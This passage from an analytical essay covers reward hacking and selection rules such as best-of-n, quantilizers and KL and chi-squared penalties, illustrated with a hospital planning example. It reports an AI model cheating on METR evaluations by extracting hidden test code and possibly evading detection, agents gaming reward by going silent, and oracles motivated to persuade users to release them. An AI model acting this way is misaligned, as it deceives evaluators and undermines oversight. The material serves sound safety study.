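| Best-of-nine | 9.0 | 0.9% | 80.2 |
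| Exponential weights, *τ* = 10 | 26.5 | 2.6% | 61.1 |

The exponential rule does worst because an exploit scores ten points higher than the best ordinary plan, which makes it 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. Soft best-of-*n* approaches this result only with a large pool, so softening the choice while generating far more plans can leave the hospital worse off than plain best-of-nine.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

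KL penalties are common in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the score comes from a reward model. The penalty keeps the trained model close to the original one, where the reward model's scores are more reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether this protects true value depends on the tails of the reward model's error.

An error is *heavy-tailed* if the share of options with an error above *t* shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of *t*. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed in the same sense under the base distribution, some rule achieves an arbitrarily high expected score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Their rule raises the probability of a score above *t* to *c*/*t*, for a constant *c*, and leaves the relative odds on each side of *t* unchanged. If the average score under the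 base distribution is zero, the expected score under the rule is at least about *c*, because the rule picks an option scoring above *t* with probability *c*/*t*. As *t* grows, the rule departs from the base distribution less often, and the KL divergence falls to zero.

For example, suppose that one option in *t*³ from the base distribution scores above *t* purely through error. If *t* is a million, such options have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A rule that picks one of them once in every 10,000 choices raises the expected score by at least 100 points. Its KL divergence from the base distribution is about 0.003 nats, roughly a sixtieth of the KL divergence from choosing the better of two options. If the share above *t* fell as exp(−*t*) instead, the same rule would have a KL divergence of about 100 nats.

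The rule in the example behaves like the base distribution 99.99% of the time. If true value has light tails, its average can barely move when the KL divergence is so small. The expected score can therefore grow without limit while the average true value barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

The theorem shows that such rules exist, not that training will find them. With a fixed penalty per nat of KL divergence, they think it more likely that the score and the divergence will grow together, in which case true value may grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a set target, because the system can then give up quality in its ordinary answers to make its rare exploits more severe. Once the expected score is very high, that loss of quality lowers it by a comparatively tiny amount.

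If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, expected true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

A similar split occurs without KL, when the chooser accepts any option above a threshold. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value does, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true value back down to the base average. The same happens with a random draw from the top fraction *q* as *q* approaches zero. For a fixed *q*, the draw's guarantee still holds, since a heavy-tailed error can have a finite mean.

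Whether a scorer's errors are independent of true value matters as much as how heavy their tails are. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value follows a standard normal distribution. The scorer is exactly right about options worth less than −1 or more than 1, but for those in between it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The scorer is unbiased and its errors are light-tailed, yet nearly all the very high scores go to mediocre options with large positive errors. They give the limiting true value as zero. It should be 1, because the best of the mediocre options need the smallest errors to score that high, but true value still stops growing however high the threshold goes.

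To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers written by a language model were roughly normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. The larger model's results for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Mixing the highest-scoring sequence into 1% of answers would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of 13 nats, about the same divergence as choosing the best of 1.7 million answers.

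This evidence suggests that the errors are light-tailed, but it isn't conclusive, because nobody can search every sequence and other reward models may differ. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, overoptimisation shouldn't occur, but the OpenAI experiments found it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, and that answers with large errors also tend to be bad.

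A bounded score, such as the hospital's, which never exceeds 110, rules out catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense. But limiting the score doesn't limit the harm an exploit can do, and it may discard useful information. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent whose rewards are clipped to a fixed range, which would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Chi-squared penalties and correlated scores

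Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan argue for chi-squared in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They define reward hacking as what happens when a score correlates with true value under the base distribution, but optimising it produces less true value than the base distribution did.

The correlation is enough for a guarantee. Let *r* be the correlation, and measure the gains in expected score and expected true value in standard deviations under the base distribution. The score is then *r* times the true value plus √(1 − *r*²) times a remainder that has variance 1 and no correlation with true value. The rule can raise the average remainder by at most √*X*, where *X* is the average of (*w* − 1)². Therefore

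gain in true value ≥ (gain in score − √(1 − *r*²) × √*X*)/*r*.

Maximising the quantity in brackets maximises a lower bound on true value. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the matching penalty strength as *σ*√(1 − *r*²), where *σ* is the standard deviation of the score. The chooser should therefore stay closer to the base distribution when the correlation *r* is weaker.

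At the hospital, the correlation between score and true value is only about 0.61, because the rare exploits are very harmful. For a draw from the top half, the formula guarantees a gain of about 5 points over an unselected plan, but the actual gain is 24. For a draw from the top tenth, it guarantees nothing, but the actual gain is 35. The guarantee is conservative because it assumes only a correlation.

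Laidlaw and colleagues study agents that act over many steps, where small changes in individual actions can add up to a very different course of events. Limiting those changes is not enough, so they compare how often each agent visits each situation and what it does there, which is called its occupancy measure. They tested the method in several simulated environments with scores that agents can exploit. In all of them, penalising changes in the occupancy measure gave better true reward than penalising changes in actions. Chi-squared often gave higher true reward than KL and was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty. When a chooser picks one finished plan from a pool, there is only one step, so the distinction between actions and occupancy disappears.

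### Why best-of-*n* needs the right pool size

Huang and colleagues ask how well any rule can choose from a pool of AI-generated answers using an imperfect score. They measure the scorer's quality by *E*, its root-mean-square error on answers from the base distribution. They compare each rule with a *comparator*, any other way of choosing answers that might have high true value. The comparator's *coverage* *C* is its average *w*². For example, a comparator that picks evenly from the best tenth of answers has a coverage of 10. The rule's regret is how much less true value it gets than the comparator.

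They prove that best-of-*N*, with a large enough pool, has a regret of at most a constant times

*R* × *C* × ln(*R*/*E*)/*N* + *E*√*N*,

where scores and true values both lie between 0 and *R*.

The first term shrinks as the pool grows, because an answer of the kind the comparator favours turns up about once in every *C* draws and a small pool may not contain one. The second term grows with the pool, because best-of-*N* can make an answer up to *N* times as likely. Its average *w*² can therefore be as high as *N*, and the Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the error becomes *E*√*N*.

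If *R* is 1, *C* is 10, *E* is 0.01, and the constant and the logarithm are both set to 1 for simplicity, the bound is 10/*N* + 0.01√*N*. It is 0.20 for 100 answers, falls to its minimum of 0.19 at about 159, and rises to 0.33 at 1,000 and 1.0 at 10,000.

Even with the best pool size, the regret bound shrinks only in proportion to *E*^(2/3), apart from logarithms, so cutting the scorer's error by a factor of 1,000 cuts the bound by a factor of only 100. Huang and colleagues show that no better analysis can improve this rate, because in some cases the regret of best-of-*N* really is that large. They also prove that no rule can guarantee a regret below *E*√*C*/4. Because this limit is proportional to *E*, another rule could still achieve a regret that shrinks in proportion to *E*.

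Best-of-*N* comes close to that standard when the comparator's average and largest ratios are both small. The pool then has to contain only slightly more answers than the largest ratio.

### InferenceTimePessimism

The rule that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, uses the linear weights that are optimal under a chi-squared penalty. It works as follows:

1. Choose a penalty strength *β*. Generate *N* answers and score them.
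2. Find the cut-off *z* at which the average of max(0, (*S* − *z*)/*β*) over the pool is 1. To do this, subtract *β* from the average score and check whether the result lies below all the scores. If it doesn't, drop the lowest score and solve for *z* again with the rest.
3. Work out the largest ratio the rule could ever need, *M* = (*R* − *z*)/*β*.
4. Generate a fresh set of answers and go through them in order. Accept each with probability max(0, (*S* − *z*)/*β*)/*M*, and return the first one accepted.
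5. If none of the *N* answers passes, return one more answer without selection.

For the ten plans with *β* = 5 and a maximum score of 100, step 2 starts at 60 − 5 = 55, which is above several of the scores. Dropping the six lowest plans gives *z* = 71, between B's 67 and D's 73. The ratios are 4.6 for G, 3.4 for E, 1.6 for I and 0.4 for D. If the ten plans represent the base distribution, the rule picks G 46% of the time, E 34%, I 16% and D 4%. *M* is 5.8, so a plan like G has a 79% chance of acceptance when the search reaches it, and one like D has a 7% chance. The search reads about six plans on average.

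This is a form of satisficing in which each option is accepted or rejected at random, with a higher score making acceptance more likely. The search can still stop before it reaches the best option.

In Best-of-*N*, *N* sets both the number of candidates and the strength of selection. InferenceTimePessimism separates the two. *β* sets the strength, and the ratio never exceeds *M*, however many answers the chooser generates. Generating more answers is no longer dangerous, because it only makes the estimate of *z* more accurate and reduces the chance that the search ends without accepting anything.

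The guarantee for the ideal version, with *z* known exactly, has a short proof. Let *C*ₚ be the rule's own average *w*². The regret is the sum of three differences:

- The comparator's true value may exceed its score, by at most *E*√*C* on average.
- The comparator's expected score may exceed the rule's, but by no more than (*β*/2)(*C* − *C*ₚ), because the rule has the highest expected score after the penalty.
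- The rule's score may exceed its true value, by at most *E*√*C*ₚ, which is never more than (*β*/2)*C*ₚ + *E*²/(2*β*).

When these are added together, *C*ₚ cancels out:

regret ≤ *E*√*C* + *βC*/2 + *E*²/(2*β*).

With *β* = *E*/√*C*, this is 2*E*√*C*, within a constant factor of the best that any rule can guarantee. In the numerical example, 2*E*√*C* is 0.063.

The actual procedure needs roughly *R*/*β* answers, times a logarithmic factor, to approximate the ideal. If *R*/*β* is 10, it needs a few dozen. Exponential weights of the same nominal strength can have ratios as high as exp(10), about 22,000, and sampling from them by this method can take a similar number of answers.

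The best *β* depends on *E* and *C*, which the chooser usually doesn't know. The procedure can also start out better than its guarantee and then get worse as *N* grows, though never worse than the guarantee.

### How it performed

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on primary-school maths problems (GSM8K), college maths and chemistry questions (from MMLU), and harder maths problems (MATH). They generated about 20,000 answers to each question and drew repeated samples from them. Four reward models scored the answers. An answer's true value was 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to unselected answers, with 8,192 answers per question to choose from, all generated by the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B. It lists the scorers from smallest to largest.

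| Task and rule | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, InferenceTimePessimism | +4.2 | +25.4 | +57.3 | +53.2 |
| GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | −12.1 | +22.5 | +58.3 | +63.7 |
| MATH, InferenceTimePessimism | +10.3 | +46.2 | +129.6 | +91.4 |
| MATH, best-of-8,192 | −20.1 | +47.5 | +133.1 | +102.1 |

With OASST, the weakest scorer, selecting the top answer lowered accuracy, and the softer rule prevented that loss. With ArmoRM, the strongest, the softer rule lost some of the accuracy gained by selecting the top answer. The same pattern appears across all four answer-writing models in the paper's tables. With OASST, InferenceTimePessimism came out ahead in 10 of 11 comparisons and tied in the other. With ArmoRM, best-of-8,192 had the higher average in 7 of 11. Many of the differences are within the margin of error.

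The comparison also somewhat favors the new rule, because it uses the best *β* for each case but a fixed, very large pool for best-of-*N*. When the researchers tuned *N* as well, the two rules performed about equally. They attribute this to the tasks, where answers are simply right or wrong. On such tasks, the ideal comparator picks evenly among the right answers, so its largest ratio equals its average ratio, and best-of-*N* should already be nearly optimal. They expect a bigger difference on tasks with finer grades of quality, such as judging whole proofs, but have not shown it. A small trial with open-ended requests was too noisy to distinguish the two rules.

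For any fixed *β*, accuracy generally rose with the budget or levelled off, except for a small dip when *β* was low and the budget small. In those cases the search often accepted no answer, and the experiments then used best-of-*N* rather than returning an unselected answer.

On one maths question that the researchers examined closely, ArmoRM's highest-scoring wrong answer scored below its highest-scoring right one. With a large enough pool, best-of-*N* is therefore certain to succeed on that question, and any penalty for distance only makes it do worse.

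### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, make this objection to chi-squared penalties in general. (Block is also an author of the InferenceTimePessimism paper.) A limit on distance from the base distribution treats all rare high-scoring options alike, whether or not the scorer is likely to be wrong about them. They propose to correct the individual scores instead, and then take the highest:

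corrected score = *S*(*x*) − *λ* × unfamiliarity of *x*.

Yu and colleagues measure unfamiliarity by reversing a technique that encourages learning agents to explore. A "curious" agent trains a small network to predict another network's output, and seeks out situations where the prediction fails, because a large error suggests that the agent hasn't seen anything similar before. Yu and colleagues instead treat a large error as a warning. They train their predictor to match the reward model's internal representation of an answer, taken from one of its middle layers. They train it on ordinary answers from the language model, without needing to know which are correct. When choosing among answers, they use the squared prediction error as the penalty. Computing it takes about as much computation as scoring the answer.

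This resembles shrinking unreliable scores, but it replaces the error variance with an estimate that the chooser can compute for each option. However, prediction error is not guaranteed to be proportional to scoring error.

In the main experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model generated up to 512 answers per question, and OASST scored them. The researchers trained the predictor only on GSM8K questions, then applied it to new GSM8K questions and to two harder sets, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard. Each cell shows the highest percentage accuracy at any pool size, followed by the accuracy at 512 answers.

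| Benchmark | Score only | Score minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the corrected score beat the best result of ordinary best-of-*n*, which InferenceTimePessimism mostly failed to do in its own experiments. The paper's table shows accuracy with the corrected score falling 1.5 points from its peak, although the paper describes a steady rise as the pool grows. The reported 15.5% improvement compares that peak with the final accuracy of best-of-*n*. With 512 answers for both methods, the improvement is still substantial, at 9.6 percentage points, or about 13%.

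On the two harder benchmarks, choosing the most familiar-looking answer regardless of its score worked best. Yu and colleagues conclude that the reward model was misleading on questions so much harder than those it was built for. The corrected score did better than the raw score on these benchmarks but was still partly misleading.

A larger predictor matched the reward model's representations more closely but led to worse choices of answer, probably because a very good predictor also succeeds on unfamiliar answers and so does not flag them. Final accuracy on GSM8K was 78.4% to 80.2% with the larger predictor, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% with the smaller ones. Predicting a randomly initialised network instead, the standard choice in work on curiosity, gave at most 74.9%. The strength of the penalty mattered less, and final accuracy was 80% to 81% when the penalty had between 60% and 80% of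 the weight.

In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The answer had also ignored an instruction to put the result in a particular format, and Yu and colleagues think this is probably why it looked unfamiliar. If so, some of the gain may come from filtering out badly formatted answers rather than bad reasoning.

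The paper also proves that the method beats best-of-*n* in a simplified model, by a margin that grows with √(ln *n*). In that model, answers are normally distributed points in a space with many dimensions. True value depends only on a few familiar dimensions and all the scorer's errors lie in the others, so the penalty removes error without removing any true value.

A hospital can't count on that separation. An excellent referral system may be unfamiliar, and the correction would lower its score for that. An exploit may also look familiar, since removing patients from the list could look like any other administrative change. The penalty would then be small, the plan would keep its score of 110, and the hospital would adopt it whenever it appeared in the pool.

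## Checking that the pool supports the guarantee

Every guarantee so far limits how much selection can multiply a risk already in the base distribution. A tenfold limit is reassuring if unselected plans have an average hidden cost of about one point, but useless if the average is 50. The proofs don't establish this average, so the hospital has to find out how the AI system produces its plans.

### How often an unselected plan is harmful

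The running example assumes that one plan in 1,000 is an exploit, but exploits may be more common in practice. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested in the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

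METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours when it counted the cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considers neither figure robust. Discarding the cheating attempts gave a very uncertain 71 hours and left no data for several informative long tasks, on which the model had apparently cheated every time. No selection rule could find a good option in a pool of such attempts, because the pool would contain only exploits.

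METR's post doesn't give the share of attempts that involved cheating. It notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate, so the hospital has to measure the rate on its own requests. The table shows the expected true value of a plan if exploits are more common than in the running example and everything else stays the same.

| Share of exploits | Unselected plan | Draw from the top half | Draw from the top tenth |
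|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 48.95 | 72.9 | 84.1 |
| 1% | 39.5 | 53.7 | −14.1 |
| 5% | −2.5 | −31.3 | −451 |

At 1%, the hospital can still gain from a mild draw. At 5%, any draw makes things worse, and the hospital should adopt nothing.

A high rate of exploits is sometimes easy to reduce. The hospital can word its request to rule out a known trick, correct the scorer, or screen plans before ranking them. If a screen catches nine exploits in ten, a rate of 1% falls to about 0.1%, and the draw from the top tenth is again worth about 84 points.

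Some exploits get through because the screen can't detect them, and showing that these are rare takes a lot of work. To be 95% confident that fewer than one plan in 1,000 is harmful, the hospital would have to establish the true value of about 3,000 randomly chosen plans and find no harmful ones. Even a clean record can be ambiguous. METR says it might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

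### Whether the plans are independent

Near-copies of a plan cause the same problem as the many routes to one corrupt state in Everitt and colleagues' example. If ten of the hospital's 100 plans are near-copies of one flawed plan and have the ten highest scores, a draw from the top ten always picks one of them. Grouping near-copies and counting each group as one option reduces the chance of picking the flawed plan to one in ten.

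The copies may mean that the AI system proposes this plan 10% of the time. A ratio cap of ten then allows the rule to pick it every time, so the problem is again the base rate. But the copies may also come in clumps, perhaps because the system wrote all 100 plans in one session and kept returning to an earlier idea. Suppose the flawed plan makes up only one in 1,000 of the plans the system writes, but always appears ten times in the same pool. One pool in 100 then contains it, and the hospital adopts it in 1% of all draws. This is still within the cap, because the proof depends only on how often a plan appears on average. But all the risk falls on that one pool in 100, where the draw is certain to pick the flawed plan. Grouping the copies would reduce the overall risk from 1% to 0.1%.

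After grouping, the hospital should still draw from ten options, so that any plan in the pool still has at most a one-in-ten chance of winning. Drawing from the top tenth of the groups instead can be much riskier. If 94 of the 100 plans are versions of evening clinics and the other six are all different, there are only seven groups. The top tenth is then just the highest-scoring group, so the hospital would be maximising.

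Checking plans one at a time won't reveal the copies. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes this point about reinforcement learning, which can narrow a model's answers to a small range that scores well. Each answer still looks good, and only measuring the whole set shows the loss of variety. *Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for language models, gives an extreme example by comparing one text repeated 512 times with 512 real texts. The repeated text scored better on two standard measures, one of how predictable the text is and one of how varied its words are. But the score on a third measure, which compares the whole set with real writing, fell from 0.96 to 0.004.

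Software that looks for exact duplicates is also easy to defeat. In another test, the researchers repeated 64 texts and added a different number to the end of each copy, which reduced the rate of exact duplicates to zero. The hospital should therefore group plans by what they would do.

Language models tend to repeat themselves. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) reports that researchers have found this both in repeated samples from one model and across different models given the same request, so asking a second AI system may not add much variety. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence from about 1.1 million poems by 16 openly available models. The poems were often repetitive on common forms and topics, but sampling at scale produced novel ones, and for especially unusual requests the variety approached that of human poets. The paper suggests asking explicitly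 for unique content. Such a request would also change the base distribution, so the hospital would have to measure the exploit rate again.

Grouping can't fix a flaw that really different plans share. One plan might strike patients off the list, another might refuse new referrals, and a third might reclassify urgent cases as routine. All three could lower recorded waits without treating anyone sooner. The hospital could group plans by how they reduce recorded waits, but only if it already suspects that the scorer goes wrong there.

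### Human-like plans or all possible plans

A base distribution can weight plans by how likely a person is to propose them, or weight all possible outputs equally. MIRI stresses that a quantilizer's safety depends strongly on this choice. Its example is an AI system that has to reduce cancer rates and could do so by making another terminal illness more common. If the base distribution gives this strategy a low probability because it is bizarre, a quantilizer is less likely to adopt it, even if it scores very well.

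On one argument, quantilizers achieve little because they amount to optimisers with a short output. The base distribution in this argument comes from tossing a coin repeatedly and reading the results as a computer program that carries out a plan. A program of *n* bits then has probability 2⁻ⁿ, provided no program is the beginning of another. The comparison is between an optimiser that picks the best plan *n* bits can describe and a quantilizer that draws from the top 2⁻ⁿ of the base distribution.

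The best *n*-bit plan alone has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so every plan in the top 2⁻ⁿ of the base distribution scores at least as well. The quantilizer therefore does at least as well as the optimiser. An optimiser with slightly more than *n* bits can also match the quantilizer. In a fixed pseudo-random list of plans from the base distribution, one from the top 2⁻ⁿ will almost certainly appear within a small multiple of 2ⁿ entries, and giving its position takes only slightly more than *n* bits.

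A draw from the top thousandth corresponds to about 10 bits of output, and a draw from the top millionth to about 20. Anyone who doubts that limiting a powerful optimiser to short outputs makes it safe would then have the same reason to doubt quantilizers.

The converse holds for any base distribution, but it isn't worrying in itself. If the list contains 1,000 plans that people might plausibly propose, an optimiser that uses ten bits to pick one can do no more harm than the worst plan on the list. The first half is worrying, but it depends on the coin tosses, which give every short program a substantial probability, including programs that no person would consider running.

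Suppose a 20-bit program describes a disastrous plan with the highest score of all. If coin tosses choose the program's bits, the plan's probability is about one in a million. A draw from the top thousandth would pick it about one time in 1,000, and a draw from the top millionth would nearly always pick it. If a human-like base distribution instead gives the plan a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, a draw from the top thousandth has at most a 1 in 10¹² chance of picking it.

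The objection is therefore sound for a uniform base distribution but much weaker for a human-like one. Everitt and colleagues had to assume that corrupt states were rare because their agent drew uniformly from the states that passed its threshold.

A human-like base distribution also has drawbacks. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* discusses a natural way to get one, by asking a language model to describe what a good person would do. A single answer is then only about as capable as such a person. Choosing among 1,000 samples adds only about ten bits of selection, which is little for the computing required. The chooser can ask for an "extremely capable" person instead, but this moves the base distribution towards plans with fewer precedents. In the extreme, the model might imitate a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist.

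A reader commented under that post that an unsafe training distribution is a bigger worry than selection. That seems right for the hospital. People who have to meet a target can also think of striking patients off a list, and a model that imitated them faithfully would propose it as often as they do. Further training for high scores also moves a model away from human-like answers before the chooser has generated any options.

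### When the base distribution is a learned imitation

A language model only predicts what people would write, and it can give some probability to things they would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines how this affects agents that maximise a reward while staying close to such a model.

Suppose the hospital's managers would never strike patients off the list, but a model trained on their past plans proposes it one time in 1,000. The KL divergence of the managers from the model is only 0.001 nats, so the model is an excellent imitation by the usual standard. If the hospital adopts one of the model's plans without selection, its divergence from the model is zero, but its divergence from the managers is infinite, because the calculation divides by the managers' zero probability of striking patients off. A draw from the top tenth can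 raise the bad plan's rate tenfold, to 1%, whereas ten times the managers' own rate is still zero.

For ordinary requests, the hospital can fix this by measuring hidden costs on the model's own plans instead of the managers' records. The guarantee then applies to the distribution the hospital draws from.

New situations are harder, because the model has to guess and past audits say little about its guesses. Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight. The proof runs as follows:

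1. Take any hypothesis about how the people behave.
2. Construct a variant that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on pursues nearly the highest possible reward.
3. The variant's program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, which is small if the event and the reward are simple to describe.
4. Until the event happens, both versions fit the data equally well, so no amount of data can lower the variant's weight below 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.

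An agent can therefore wait for such an event and then pursue nearly maximal reward, while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays at most Δ bits. If Δ is 20, this limit is about 14 nats across all its later actions. The agent can do this even though the people the imitator learned from would never behave this way.

More data helps only because the simplest new events occur and are then no longer new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

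They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified model wrote the student's. The agent's reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded, as scored by another model. The researchers limited the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to stay silent too, and each empty reply earned a neutral 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it only partly succeeded in keeping both sides silent.

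Most of the divergence came at the start, because once the conversation had fallen silent, Mixtral itself predicted more silence. When the researchers lengthened the conversations without raising the limit, silence stayed about as common under the 10-nat limit and became more common under the 20-nat limit. GPT-3.5 judged the unmodified model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons.

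An agent limited to 10 nats of divergence from the model can adopt any behaviour that the model produces at least once in about 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly doesn't respond to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you", so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the model.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was a simple behaviour, but not for the reason the theory would predict, which is that it earned a high reward. The theorem also concerns an imitator that no computer can run. The limits on divergence were loose by the standards of choosing from a pool. Best-of-*n* needs about 60,000 options to reach 10 nats and more than a billion to reach 20, whereas a draw from the top tenth diverges by 2.3 nats. If a model produces some behaviour once in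 22,000 answers, that draw picks it at most once in 2,200. The danger grows with stronger selection and with repeated choices.

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a *pessimistic* imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three hypotheses about the managers put the probability of evening clinics at 30%, 35% and 40%, and the probability of striking patients off the list at 0%, 0.1% and 0.2%. The pessimistic imitator uses 30% and 0%. Its probabilities add up to less than 1, and it asks a person for help the rest of the time.

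If the set includes the true description of the managers, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they do, so a ratio cap or KL limit relative to the imitator also holds relative to the managers. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator at a practical scale. The researchers suggest that several models together might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same possibility. The method would also rule out good plans that no person would have proposed.

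### When the proposer gains from the choice

A ratio cap protects the hospital only if the base distribution isn't skewed against the hospital's interests. A proposer with a stake in the choice, such as one whose training rewards it for getting a particular kind of plan adopted, could fill the whole pool with versions of that plan, and a random draw would always select one. The audit may not catch this if the proposer behaves differently when it recognises a test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial situational awareness and reasoned about the evaluation environment.

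In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) study an extreme case involving an *oracle*, an AI system that can only answer questions. They assume that at least one possible answer would persuade users to release the oracle, and that release brings the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward will then give such an answer. They propose two designs that remove the incentive to do so.

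The first, a *counterfactual oracle*, earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer, waits for the outcome, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, people read the answer. The oracle therefore does best by giving the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it. This also removes the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies, a risk that *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes for oracles that choose whichever answer is most likely to come true.

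The hospital could use this design for the scorer that forecasts waiting times. It is less suitable for proposing plans, because the oracle's reward requires an outcome even when nobody has read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone also tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. Forecasts can also become less accurate when people act on them. In their simulation, publishing a forecast of a company's profit changed that profit, and the oracle's error disappeared for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

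The second design, a *low-bandwidth oracle*, picks from a fixed list of answers that its users already consider safe. At the hospital, people could write 100 plans and let the AI system choose one, so its choice would convey less than seven bits. If the AI system writes the plans, this protection is gone, because the text of each plan can carry thousands of bits.

The low-bandwidth oracle's reward must depend only on its current answer, since a series of harmless answers could otherwise add up to harm. To judge answers that are hard to check, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the research project the oracle picks and a random one from the list, then rewarding the oracle for the difference in their results. A hospital group could do the same by trying the chosen plan at one site and a random plan at another.

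A human scorer adds another weakness, because people may give high scores to plans that are merely well argued. *Artificial Influence* (2023) notes that an AI system can write many candidate replies and choose the most persuasive one. A hospital that picks its reviewers' favorite from a pool of 100 plans selects for persuasiveness in much the same way, even if the proposer has no stake in the result.

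*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive current models can be. In one, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, a group that included four world champions. In another, AI systems raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers. The researchers had instructed the systems to persuade, and nobody was reviewing a pool of plans, so the figures don't show how far AI persuasion would shift a reviewer's scores.

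Limiting the length and speed of an AI system's replies may be a partial remedy. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers held an AI system to about the debaters' length and speed, it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching. The hospital could similarly ask for short plans in a fixed format and not let reviewers discuss them with the proposer. But the restricted AI system was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, who shifted opinions by 9.7 points compared with a neutral conversation.

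## Setting the strength of selection and testing it

Once the hospital has estimated how often the AI system proposes exploits, it can work out how strongly to select. It controls that strength through the pool size *n* for best-of-*n*, the fraction *q* for a top-fraction draw, or the temperature *τ* for a soft choice.

### The best setting for the hospital

When the hospital draws from the top fraction *q*, the ordinary plans it might adopt score between about 100 − 100*q* and 100, so they average 100 − 50*q*. The draw picks an exploit with probability 0.001/*q*. Each exploit costs 1,000 points and takes the place of an ordinary plan worth nearly 100, so exploits deduct about 1.1/*q* points on average. Therefore

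expected true value ≈ 100 − 50*q* − 1.1/*q*.

A smaller *q* reduces the first deduction and increases the second. The derivative, −50 + 1.1/*q*², is zero at *q* = √(1.1/50) ≈ 0.15. A draw from the top 15% is worth 85.3 points, with the two deductions equal at about 7.4 points each.

The lowest score allowed into the draw at this setting is also about 85. The best cut-off equals the value of the draw for the same reason that the house seller's lowest acceptable price equalled what he could expect to get by waiting.

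The next table shows the best setting for each rule at an exploit rate of 0.1%, and how that setting performs if the rate is really 1%. The exponential weights are those of soft best-of-*n* with a very large pool.

| Rule | Best setting at 0.1% | Value at 0.1% | Value of that setting at 1% | Best possible at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-fraction draw | *q* = 0.15 | 85.3 | 20.1 | 53.9 (*q* = 0.47) |
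| Best-of-*n* | *n* = 9 | 80.2 | −4.3 | 45.4 (*n* = 2) |
| Exponential weights | *τ* = 18 | 72.0 | −14.4 | 40.1 (*τ* ≈ 165) |

An unselected plan is worth 39.5 points at the higher rate, so all three settings that were best at 0.1% now do worse than no selection.

### What a wrong estimate costs

Overestimating the rate of exploits does much less harm than underestimating it. If exploits are ten times rarer than the hospital thought, *q* = 0.15 gives 91.8 points, which is 3.5 fewer than the 95.3 from the best setting, about 0.05. Underestimating the rate tenfold loses 33.8 points.

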